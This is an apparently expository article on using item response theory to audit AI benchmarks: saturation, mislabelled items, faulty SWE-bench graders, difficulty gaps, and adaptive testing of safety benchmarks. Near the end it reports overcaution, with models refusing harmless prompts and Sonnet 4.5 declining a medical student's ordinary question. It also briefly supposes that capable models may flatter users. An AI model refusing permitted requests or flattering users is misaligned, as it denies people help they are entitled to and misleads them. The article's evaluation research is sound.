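*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audited 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items in total, using the answers of 12 models. It fitted the 4PL with PSN-IRT, a method that uses two small neural networks. The first receives only a code for a model's identity and outputs its ability, θ. The second receives only a code for an item's identity and outputs its discrimination, difficulty, floor and ceiling (a, b, c and d). The 4PL formula converts these five numbers into the chance that the model passes the item, and training adjusts both networks until these chances match the observed results as closely as possible.

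The formula is therefore the ordinary 4PL, and only the fitting method is new. Neither network takes the text of an item as input, so adding an item requires collecting answers to it and retraining.

PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80.0% of the answers that Zhou and colleagues held out, compared with 72.1% for a 4PL model fitted by maximum likelihood. But a 1PL version of the same networks reached 79.5%, so most of the improvement came from the fitting method rather than the extra parameters. With only twelve answers per item to estimate four parameters, the averages below are more reliable than the values for single items.

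| Benchmark | Average difficulty | Average discrimination | Average ceiling | Headroom (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.42 |
| MATH | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| MBPP | −0.35 | 1.36 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| BBH | −0.60 | 1.38 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| HumanEval | −0.64 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
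| GSM8K | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| MMLU | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| HellaSwag | −1.04 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| ARC-C | −1.16 | 1.28 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

Headroom is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model tested. Here it is averaged over each benchmark and given in percentage points of score per unit of ability. A model one unit more able than the best of the twelve would score about 1.5 points higher on TheoremQA and less than half a point higher on GSM8K. Even the hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1, while DeepSeek-V3, one of the top models, had an ability above 3. Measured by headroom, all 11 benchmarks were close to saturation, and the strongest models have improved a lot since.

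Whether a dataset is saturated depends on which models are used to measure it. The headroom measure comes from *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), which covered 29 datasets and 18 models. At that time HellaSwag, which tests common sense, was among the best datasets for separating strong models. Four years later it was the second easiest of the 11 datasets.

The table also shows that low average discrimination isn't always a reason to drop a benchmark. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the lowest average discrimination and MATH had the highest. For a model with an ability of 3, however, a 2PL item with GPQA Diamond's average parameters gives information of about 0.056, compared with 0.015 for one with MATH's. The MATH item is steeper but far too easy for such a model.

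Zhou and colleagues were too quick to conclude from the low ceilings of TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond that the questions were flawed. GPQA Diamond's average ceiling of 0.64 implies that no model, however able, would score much above 64%, but newer models have scored far higher. Many of its questions were evidently too hard for the twelve models in the panel.

### A smaller set of items for ranking strong models

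The same study tested whether a selected subset of items could rank models better than the full set. It compared the rankings with human preferences from two public sites where people vote on models' answers. It measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

Among the stronger models, the full set of 41,871 items had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.71 for the 400 items with the most Fisher information and 0.90 for the top 1,000. These values imply a comparison of seven models, which form 21 pairs. The full set agreed with the human ranking on 13 pairs, and the top 1,000 items agreed on 20.

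Selecting by discrimination worked much worse. The 1,000 most discriminating items separated weak models from strong ones, but the strong models all got practically the same score on them.

When weaker models joined the comparison, the correlation for the 1,000 most informative items was only 0.69, against 0.64 for the full set. With ten models, this means that 38 of the 45 pairs were in the right order instead of 37. If both comparisons used the same 1,000 items, then the selected set ordered seven more pairs of strong models correctly than the full set did, but six fewer pairs involving a weak model. Rodriguez and colleagues call this trade-off the "bandwidth-fidelity dilemma", because a test of a given length can measure a narrow range of ability precisely or a wide range roughly.

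Seven models is a very small sample, and the items were chosen using answers from the same models they were then used to rank. People's votes reflect style as well as accuracy. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a short test for strong models, but it needs to be repeated on models whose answers were not used to choose the items.

### What makes an item discriminate poorly

Some items have almost no discrimination, and on items with negative discrimination, weaker models do better than stronger ones. One HellaSwag item in the audit had a discrimination of 0.004. It describes a girl talking in her yard, and the model has to choose what she does next. The options include dropping a toy into a lake and cleaning leaves off the lawn with a squeegee, and nothing in the description favours either.

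Ambiguity like this is one of several causes. A negative slope usually comes from a wrong answer key. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random matches a wrong key 25% of the time, while a model that gives the true answer 95% of the time matches it at most 5% of the time. The table lists the main causes and the patterns they tend to leave.

| Cause | Usual pattern | What else can produce it |
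|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Passes become rarer as ability rises | A correct key and a mistake that strong models share |
| Ambiguous wording | Strong models split between answers | A question too hard for every model in the panel |
| Guessing | Weak models pass at about the chance rate | A clue in the wording |
| Memorised answer | Some models pass whatever their ability | Unusual skill in one subject |
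| Faulty grader | Nearly every model fails | A very hard item |
| A different ability | Passes are unrelated to θ or fall with it | A wrong key or an ambiguous question |

Fitted item curves are a good way to tell a wrong answer key from a hard question. Land and Bikel fit each item's curve twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0. The chance of a pass rises with ability when the ceiling is 1, even if only at high ability, but when the ceiling is 0 it starts at the value of the floor parameter and falls. An item is suspect if the falling curve fits better. Excluding items without a clear answer, 95% of the 200 most suspect items had wrong labels, compared with 72.5% when items were ranked by low 2PL discrimination.

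This check isn't fully independent, because a language model made the final judgement on each label by combining the opinions of several strong models. The method flags items on which strong models reject the official answer, so the method and the check will tend to agree. If strong models share a false belief, both will mark a correct official answer as wrong. That risk is greater for alignment items. For example, if more capable models were also more inclined to flatter users, the official answers in a sound test of flattery would appear to be wrong.

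Land and Bikel had to read the items to learn how labels came to be wrong, because the curves don't show this. Some errors came from how a benchmark was built, such as a rule that the response written to a certain format always wins. In one item, the official best answer on business etiquette in Japan claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors were carried over unchanged from older datasets. A third group of items had no single best answer.

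In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used simpler statistics, such as the correlation between passing an item and a model's total score. Under the 1PL this correlation must be positive, because every item becomes easier as ability rises. They flagged items with unusually low or negative values on nine benchmarks, and experts found flaws in up to 84% of the questions they inspected. Truong and colleagues note that correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest in the model rankings.

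Memorised answers are harder to identify. Zhou and colleagues treat an unusually high floor, meaning that the weakest models often pass the item, as a warning sign. They give the example of a psychology question with a floor of 0.75, whose text is available online. But a question can also have a high floor because it is easy for those models. Memorisation also doesn't always make items look easier. In *BenchMarker* (2026), items flagged for contamination had a lower average difficulty than other items on MMLU (−0.42 against −0.06) but a higher one on the common-sense benchmark CQA (−0.10 against −0.22).

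Wrong labels are a better test of memorisation, because little else would explain a model's agreement with them. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model that scores responses for use in training) that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, and the response matrix doesn't show which.

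Human readers can also misjudge items. Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 SQuAD items by hand and found many more errors among those with negative discrimination. But the three readers agreed only modestly on which items were correct, flawed or wrong, with a reliability coefficient of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### When the grader is wrong

SWE-bench Verified shows how a faulty grader can make a task look difficult. In each of its 500 tasks, a model gets some software and a description of a problem to fix, and tests that the model can't see then grade its fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that three annotators checked every task before release, and that Epoch AI had earlier estimated the remaining error rate at 5–10%.

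OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails.
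- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for two others.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark may have been nearly saturated even with about a fifth of its tasks unsolved.

An item response model would give most of these tasks a high difficulty or a low ceiling, as it would for sound but very hard tasks. Memorisation can hide the fault further. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning correctly recalled which software version had introduced a parameter required by the tests but not by the description. If newer and more capable models are also more likely to have memorised such details, weak models will fail these tasks and strong models will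 pass them. The fitted discrimination will then be high, as it is for an excellent item, and only someone who reads the tests will find the fault.

### Measuring which difficulty levels are missing

Even if every item in a benchmark is sound, it can have too many items at one level of difficulty and none at another. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined this on 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They fitted the 1PL to each benchmark, with a guessing floor for multiple-choice questions. For most benchmarks, they used 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. They then rescaled the difficulties from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest.

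Their first measure is the distance between a benchmark's difficulties and a target distribution, which by default is uniform, with items spread evenly from 0 to 1. If z_i is the i-th lowest difficulty among n items, then

distance = (1/n) Σ |z_i − (i − ½)/n|

This is the average distance items would have to move to be evenly spread. The second measure, the largest gap, is the greatest distance between neighbouring difficulties.

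Suppose a benchmark has five items, at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. To be evenly spread at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, they would have to move by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The distance is the average of these moves, 0.22. The largest gap is 0.7, between the items at 0.3 and 1.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from uniform | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
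| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. A large distance matters when two models differ more at some difficulties than at others, because the benchmark's score then depends on which difficulties it favours. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can distort the difference between the models' scores. If the difference between their pass rates never changes faster than a steady 40 percentage points over the full difficulty scale, MATH-500's distance of 0.164 can distort their score difference by at most 0.4 × 0.164, or 6.6 percentage points.

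The gaps in the smallest benchmarks are less surprising given how few items they have. If the difficulties of 30 items were placed at random between 0 and 1, with one at each end, the largest gap would average about 0.14. AIME26's largest gap is smaller than that, and AIME24's is only somewhat larger. HumanEval's largest gap is harder to attribute to chance, since the average for 164 randomly placed items would be about 0.035.

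### Improvements that a benchmark can miss

Sun and colleagues also prove that the largest gap limits which improvements a benchmark can detect. Suppose a model improves by at least some fixed amount across a band of difficulties of width w. If w is no larger than the largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test does better than chance, however many times the model answers each item. If w is larger, a test can detect the improvement given enough repeated answers.

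If training raises a model's pass rate from 40% to 90% at every difficulty between 0.4 and 0.9, the model improves over half the scale, but its pass rate on each of the five items above stays the same because none of them lies in that band. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore detect the improvement only 5% of the time. If the band were 0.75 wide, it would have to include at least one item. With 100 attempts per item before and after training, the test in their proof would then detect the improvement at least 85% of the time.

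The worst case, in which an improvement stops exactly at the edges of a gap, would contradict the 1PL formula used to estimate the difficulties. Under that formula, extra ability raises the chance of passing every item, most of all those near the model's ability. The experiments by Kordi and colleagues showed that training can have uneven effects, but those effects shrank with distance in difficulty and didn't end abruptly.

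### Filling the gaps

Sun and colleagues built BenchFill to fill gaps in difficulty by searching for a new item at the gap's midpoint. In each round, it takes the four known items closest to the target and has a language model rewrite each one four times. A second language model checks the answers. The original 12 models then attempt every valid rewrite, and the 1PL estimates its difficulty with the models' abilities held fixed. Good rewrites serve as starting points for the next round. In one case, a chess problem with 6 black rooks on an 8-by-8 board became one with 7 on a 9-by-9 board, and its difficulty rose from 0.864 to 0.886, almost exactly the target.

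Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the sum of the three largest difficulty gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 33%. Perfectly placed items would have achieved 35%, and rewriting random items achieved 18%. All 24 new items passed review by human experts.

These figures show that the search can reach its target, but they probably overstate its precision. The chosen items were on average within 0.005 of the target, measured by the same noisy estimates that BenchFill had used to choose them. Measured on a fresh set of answers, they would probably be further from it. The search can also require many model responses. On the AIME benchmarks, a full run of eight rounds produces 128 rewrites, and having 12 models answer each one 32 times would take almost 50,000 responses for one new item.

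Sun and colleagues also tested whether filling gaps helps detect real improvements. They fine-tuned three models to improve at difficulty levels near a gap in AIME24, AIME25 or AIME26. The original benchmarks detected none of the three improvements, but adding one BenchFill item to each benchmark made all three detectable.

The published averages make this result less impressive, because nearly all the detected improvement came from a single new item. On AIME26, the score rose by 0.208 points on the original 30 items and by 3.427 points with the new item included, so the pass rate on the new item rose by 100 points. On the other two benchmarks, the new item's pass rate rose by about 72 and 84 points. The experiment shows that a benchmark needs an item where training had its effect to detect an improvement, but one item can't show that the model improved across a whole band of difficulty.

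### How much depends on the scale

Sun and colleagues chose IRT over failure rates because they wanted difficulty to depend on which models fail an item as well as how many. But when every model has answered every item, the 1PL model ranks items in the same order as failure rates do and changes only the spacing between them. Both of the new measures depend on that spacing.

The difficulty levels are also spaced more coarsely than the number of items suggests. On many of the benchmarks, 12 models made four attempts at each item, so an item can have from 0 to 48 passes. Without a guessing floor, items with the same number of passes get the same difficulty, so ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles can have at most 49 distinct difficulties. Its largest gap must therefore be at least 1/48 (about 0.021), and is actually 0.027. More attempts per item might shrink such gaps without any new items.

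A 2PL fit might space the items differently. The 1PL was the better choice by the Bayesian criterion on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. The 2PL was better on the other four (AMC23, AIME24, AIME25 and Gaokao2023en), but its estimates there were unstable. All four were among the eight benchmarks that received new items, and the 2PL's advantage was largest on AMC23, which had the largest gap.

Rescaling difficulties to a range of 0 to 1 makes every value depend on the easiest and hardest items. If five items have fitted difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the distance from uniform is 0.06 and the largest gap is 0.25. Adding one item at 3 squeezes the other five into the lower half of the scale, which raises the distance to 0.15 and the largest gap to 0.5. The benchmark now exceeds the distance threshold of 0.10, although the first five items have not changed. Items with wrong keys or faulty tests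 are likely to be the hardest in a benchmark, so an auditor should look for them before measuring coverage.

The uniform target is the hardest choice to defend. Sun and colleagues prove that it is the safest one when nobody knows at which difficulties two models will differ. But the proof assumes that equal lengths of the difficulty scale are equally important, and the choice of scale is a convention. Items at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 are evenly spaced in 1PL difficulty, whereas a model with an ability of 0 would fail them at unevenly spaced rates of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. If the analyst had started with failure rates instead, the same proof would support spacing those evenly.

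Some practical evidence supports an even spread of difficulty. When Sun and colleagues removed items from eight maths benchmarks to make their difficulties more uniform, the average rank correlation with the other maths benchmarks rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing items at random left it at about 0.90. About 60% of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math. An evaluator with a specific purpose can do better by choosing a spread of difficulties that suits it. Most items should be close to the models' abilities if the aim is to compare two strong models, whereas following a model through training requires items that cover the range of ability it will pass through.

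### What a test loses when weak items go

Deleting every item with low or negative discrimination would raise a benchmark's average quality by the usual statistics, but it could also remove part of what the benchmark is meant to test. Discrimination measures how well an item agrees with the rest of the test, so an item that measures an ability few other items measure tends to score lower. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists this, along with ambiguity and wrong answer keys, as a possible reason why some MMLU-Pro items discriminate poorly despite expert review. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that two sound items can be negatively correlated if a benchmark measures several abilities.

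Imagine a safety benchmark with 90 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 10 harmless ones, which it should answer.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (of 90) | Harmless requests answered (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Moderate | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Permissive | 70 | 9 | 79 |

The models with the highest total scores do worst on the ten harmless requests, so these items have negative discrimination and an automatic filter would delete them. A program that refuses everything would then get full marks on the remaining items.

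Repeated filtering makes this worse. Each round of deletions moves the ability estimates closer to what most of the remaining items measure, so items that measure something else look weaker than before. Saturated items are also useful, because an item that every current model passes can still detect a regression in a later model.

It is safer to treat a poor statistic as a reason to read the item. Items with a wrong answer key or a faulty test can be fixed and kept. Ambiguous questions usually have to be removed. An item that measures a second ability belongs on a separate scale, with enough similar items to estimate that ability properly.

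## Safety benchmarks on which most models score near the maximum

Safety benchmarks saturate easily, because developers train their models directly to refuse plainly harmful requests. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts written by people, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked whether IRT can still separate such models, and whether it can rank models with far fewer items than the full benchmarks.

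### Six benchmarks with very uneven items

They fitted the 2PL separately to six benchmarks. Responses to four came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard on which a language model judges each response. Only the judge's top safety grade counted as a pass, so a slightly careless answer and a disastrous one both scored 0. They tested 29 models themselves on the other two benchmarks, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, which are multiple-choice.

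| Benchmark | Content | Models | Items | Spread of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Prompts in 314 risk categories | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Hostile prompts written by people | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 77 | 400 | 0.61 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice safety questions | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Basic requests in five harm areas | 77 | 100 | 0.46 |
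| WMDP-Bio | Biology knowledge useful for weapons | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 |

WMDP-Bio differs from the other benchmarks because it counts a correct answer as unsafe. A model that knows no biology and guesses among four options would score 75% safe, so θ on this benchmark mostly measures how little biology a model knows.

The last column is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the fitted discriminations divided by their mean. A high value usually means many items have flat curves and a few have very steep ones. An item's maximum information is a²/4, so the maximum for an item with a = 2 is sixteen times that for an item with a = 0.5. Benchmarks with a wide spread should therefore gain most from careful item selection. Some of the spread may be noise, though, since two of the three highest values come from the benchmarks with only 29 models.

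A negative discrimination is one of the best signs that an item has a wrong label, but the fit also forced every discrimination to be positive. An item that cautious models fail more often than permissive ones would therefore get a discrimination near zero.

### Three steps of an adaptive test

In adaptive testing, the evaluator starts with θ = 0, gives the model the item with the most Fisher information at that value, updates θ from the response, and repeats. The item parameters stay fixed because earlier models' responses have already determined them.

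With a standard normal prior on ability, the updated θ is the value that solves

θ = Σ a_j (x_j − P_j(θ))

where x_j is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, P_j is the predicted chance of a pass, and the sum covers the items used so far. Each term is the surprise in one response multiplied by the item's discrimination. A pass on an item that the model was sure to pass adds almost nothing.

Suppose the pool holds five harmful requests, and a refusal counts as a pass.

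| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | At θ = 0.49 | At θ = 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 | used | used |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.78 | used |
| C | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| E | 1.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

At θ = 0, item A is the most informative. The model refuses, and the equation gives θ = 1.5 × (1 − 0.675) = 0.49.

Item B is now the best choice. The model refuses again, and θ rises to 1.12, which is the sum of the two weighted surprises, 1.5 × 0.157 + 2 × 0.441.

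Item E comes third, and this time the model complies, a failure that brings the estimate of θ back to 1.00. Item C's curve is as steep as B's, but the item is now far too easy. Item D's curve is too flat for the item to be worth using at any point.

The standard error is 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 under the root comes from the prior. It starts at 1 and falls to 0.82, 0.66 and 0.61. Reducing it to 0.3 would take at least nine more items as good as B, all with difficulties close to the model's ability.

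### Where the method came from

Spagliardi and colleagues took this procedure from Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann and colleagues designed to track a model during training. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the 2PL to 102 language models on each of six capability benchmarks, then tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints (saved versions from successive points in training) of six other models. The table shows the averages with 50 items per benchmark.

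| Items and scoring | Error in predicted rank | Jumpiness of training curve | Correlation with training progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| Random items, θ | 11.1 | 15.7 | 0.69 |
| Adaptive items, θ | 8.8 | 6.5 | 0.86 |

The first measure uses a checkpoint's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. Scoring by θ instead of accuracy produced most of the improvement on this measure, while the smoother training curves came mainly from choosing items adaptively. Accuracy on the full benchmarks was slightly worse than the 50 adaptive items at predicting ranks (9.1) and tracking training progress (0.85), and its training curves were much noisier (23.8).

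Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions: a random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive sample. It delayed saturation too. Over the last 30% of one model's training, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stayed flat, while the ability estimate θ from 500 adaptive items kept rising.

Any fixed number of items will be more than some models need and too few for others. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test at a set standard error, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a system with this kind of stopping rule. ATLAS uses the 3PL, fitted to more than 3,000 models, and picks each item at random from the five most informative so that the same few items don't appear in every test.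 With a target standard error of 0.1, it used an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items.

Its estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, compared with about 0.08 if errors were normal with a standard error of 0.1. The standard error formula assumes that the item parameters are exactly right and that a single ability is enough to explain the responses, so a test that stops at a chosen precision may be less precise than it appears.

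ATLAS discards items that more than 95% of models pass before it fits the item response model. That makes sense for common-sense questions, but it would probably remove a large part of a benchmark like Anthropic Red Team.

### How many items a safety ranking needs

To test the short versions, Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models at random, fitted the item parameters to the rest, and ranked the ten using a subset of items. They compared this ranking with the ranking by raw score on the full benchmark, and repeated the process 70 to 100 times. They aimed for an average rank correlation of 0.90, which puts a typical model a little more than one place from its full-benchmark rank.

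They also built fixed subsets, which every model answers. The best IRT-based method builds a subset by repeatedly adding the item that most reduces the total standard error across the training models. The table shows the agreement at the smallest tested size at which adaptive selection reached the target.

| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random items, raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
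| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 (target missed) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection reached 0.90 with 99.9% fewer items on AIR-Bench, 95% fewer on Anthropic Red Team, 94% fewer on WMDP-Bio and 80% fewer on SimpleSafetyTests. Fixed subsets needed somewhat more items, saving 99.8% on AIR-Bench and between 80% and 92% on the other three. The abstract of the conference version gives lower savings for AIR-Bench, 99.7% and 99.0%, which would mean about 17 and 57 items. The minimum number of items evidently depends on details of the analysis.

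Much of the reduction in test items doesn't require IRT. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items scored in the ordinary way reached an agreement of 0.93, almost the same as 38 adaptive ones. This cuts the number of items by more than 99%, which is possible because the benchmark has far more items than are needed to rank ten models. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptive ones from the start. Adaptive selection kept its advantage longest on Anthropic Red Team, where random selection needed more than 260 items to match it.

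SafetyBench is the benchmark on which adaptive selection clearly failed. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000. Adaptive selection had done better at first (0.71 against 0.46 with 19 items), so the items it added later seem to have been badly chosen. One likely cause is that only 19 training models remained after ten were set aside. With 11,435 curves each fitted to only 19 answers, many of the steepest will be steep by chance. The steepest items may also cover only some of SafetyBench's seven topics. A version that forced the fixed subset to include all levels of difficulty reached 0.91, which fits the second explanation.

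The amount of money adaptive testing can save also varies. Testing 29 models on the full SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio cost about $100 and took a day. Adaptive testing is more attractive when people must judge each response or when each item is a long task for an agent.

A short test that ranks models well can still be a poor way to find out whether a particular model is safe. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, a test of six random harmful requests will miss the problem 94% of the time. The fixed subsets also leave out any item that every model in the training set passed, so they can't detect a later model's failure on those items.

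### Does IRT separate models at the ceiling?

The 67 models that scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team had fitted abilities between 1.19 and 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that models with similar raw scores, such as 0.957 and 0.999, can differ by nearly five standard units of safety.

On 1,000 items, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 failures and 1 failure, a difference that is hidden when both are summarized as "over 95%". The difference is clear without a statistical model. If failures were independent, the gap of 42 would be more than six standard errors.

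The case where all 1,000 items are identical, with a = 1, shows how much of the gap in θ comes from the formula alone. The estimate of θ − b is then the log-odds of the raw score, so IRT uses no information beyond the number of failures.

| Failures of 1,000 | θ − b | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 3.08 | 0.15 |
| 43 | 3.10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 5.81 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 6.21 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

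The gap between 43 failures and 1 is 3.8 units, so a stretch nearly as large as the published one appears even when the items give no information about which failures matter.

Stretching the scale near the maximum also magnifies noise. Going from 44 failures to 43 raises θ by 0.02, but going from 2 to 1 raises it by 0.69, and with no failures the estimate is infinite unless a prior keeps it finite. One mistake by the judge could move a top model's estimate by more than half a unit. The standard error grows because nearly every response is predictable. If P is the probability of passing an item, P(1 − P) is about 0.04 per item for the model with 43 failures and about 0.001 for the model with one. A thousand items therefore provide about as much information about the second model as one excellent item would.

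A prior lowers the reported standard error only by adding an assumption. With the standard normal prior, the last standard error drops from 1.00 to about 0.7 on the same responses. That prior also makes "standard units" misleading, because the unit is evidently not the standard deviation of these models' abilities. With 67 models at 1.19 or above, the other ten would have to average about −8 for the mean ability to be zero.

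The 2PL adds a weight to each failure, equal to the item's discrimination (a) in the update equation. Suppose two models each fail ten items, but the first fails items with a = 2 and the second fails items with a = 0.5. Their raw scores are equal, but their weighted failures total 20 and 5, so the first model gets a lower θ. This weighting could be valuable if items with low discrimination mostly reflect ambiguous requests or errors by the judge.

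When two models answer the same items, the 2PL gives them the same θ if their passes, weighted by item discrimination, have the same sum, however hard the failed items are. Li, Tang and colleagues give an example of two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, and they point out that the first did better on harder items. This raised its ability estimate because those items were also more discriminating. The guessing floor in their 3PL reduces the credit for passing a very hard item, since the pass may be luck.

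The 2PL weights don't reflect how bad a failure is. A request for help with a biological weapon could have a flat curve because models fail it for unrelated reasons, and the 2PL would then give a failure on it little weight.

The weighting changed the rankings little. The rank correlation between θ and the raw score was at least 0.97 on every benchmark, and on Anthropic Red Team the 67 high-scoring models make up most of the ranking. Using raw scores as the standard for judging the short tests also makes it hard to argue that θ reveals differences that raw scores miss. A better check would estimate θ from half the items and test whether it predicts failures on the other half better than a simple count does. Spagliardi and colleagues don't report such a check. They acknowledge that their check of the fit compares predicted and observed pass rates on the same data used to produce the fit.

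### What a near-perfect score means for safety

A score of 99% on a maths benchmark means the test is too easy for the model, but the same score on a set of harmful requests may be what the developer was trying to achieve. The developer then has no reason to add harder items just to lower the score.

A model that scores 99% on a safety benchmark can still give many harmful answers. If people send a model a million harmful requests, a failure rate of 0.1% means a thousand harmful answers, and a rate of 0.3% means three thousand. A 1,000-item test can barely distinguish these rates, since a model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing every item. Attackers also search for requests that produce harmful answers, and these may not be among the requests that evaluators chose to test.

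A model can also score high by refusing too much. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that the Qwen 3.5 models responded safely to 98–99% of harmful prompts but answered only 78–84% of harmless ones that looked suspicious. Across all the models it tested, safety scores and needless refusals had a rank correlation of 0.84.

On tests of dangerous abilities, scores near the maximum are a warning sign. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run an influence campaign, and the model scored in the range associated with a risk threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated. A saturated test can't measure how far a model's ability extends beyond the top of the scale.

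### Harder items

The obvious remedy is to write harder items. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its 6,000 handwritten single-message prompts had become saturated, so it generated 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless prompts to replace them. The new harmful prompts had better-disguised purposes, and the harmless ones included elaborate justifications or academic framing.

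| Model | Safe responses to harder harmful prompts | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts (English) | Refusals of harder harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Every model still responded safely to the harmful prompts more than 98% of the time. Making a request less explicit was not enough to make it difficult, at least for these models.

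Refusal rates on the harmless prompts did differ between models, but the order was unexpected. Sonnet 4.5 had one of the two lowest rates on the ordinary prompts and the highest on the harder ones. In one example, a medical student describes a hospital presentation in detail and then asks for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined because it treated the detail as a possible attempt to look legitimate, while Opus 4.6 answered.

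A 2PL with a single ability and positive slopes can't produce this reversal, because the model with the higher θ would have the higher expected score on both sets. Part of the reversal comes from the choice of topics, because the ordinary set included questions about powerful explosives, and Opus 4.6 was more cautious with those. But the elaborate framing also seems to have tested a different tendency, suspicion of long explanations, rather than higher levels of the original one, so "harder" is not quite the right word for the new items.

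### More responses

A larger sample can detect smaller differences. The gap of 0.1 percentage points between the two Opus models on harmful prompts is statistically significant because, with 70,000 prompts, its standard error is about 0.05 points. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, too large to detect the gap. However, when Anthropic's staff read the responses, they found no meaningful difference in safety between the models. With enough prompts, almost any two models will show a statistically significant difference, and someone still has to judge whether it matters.

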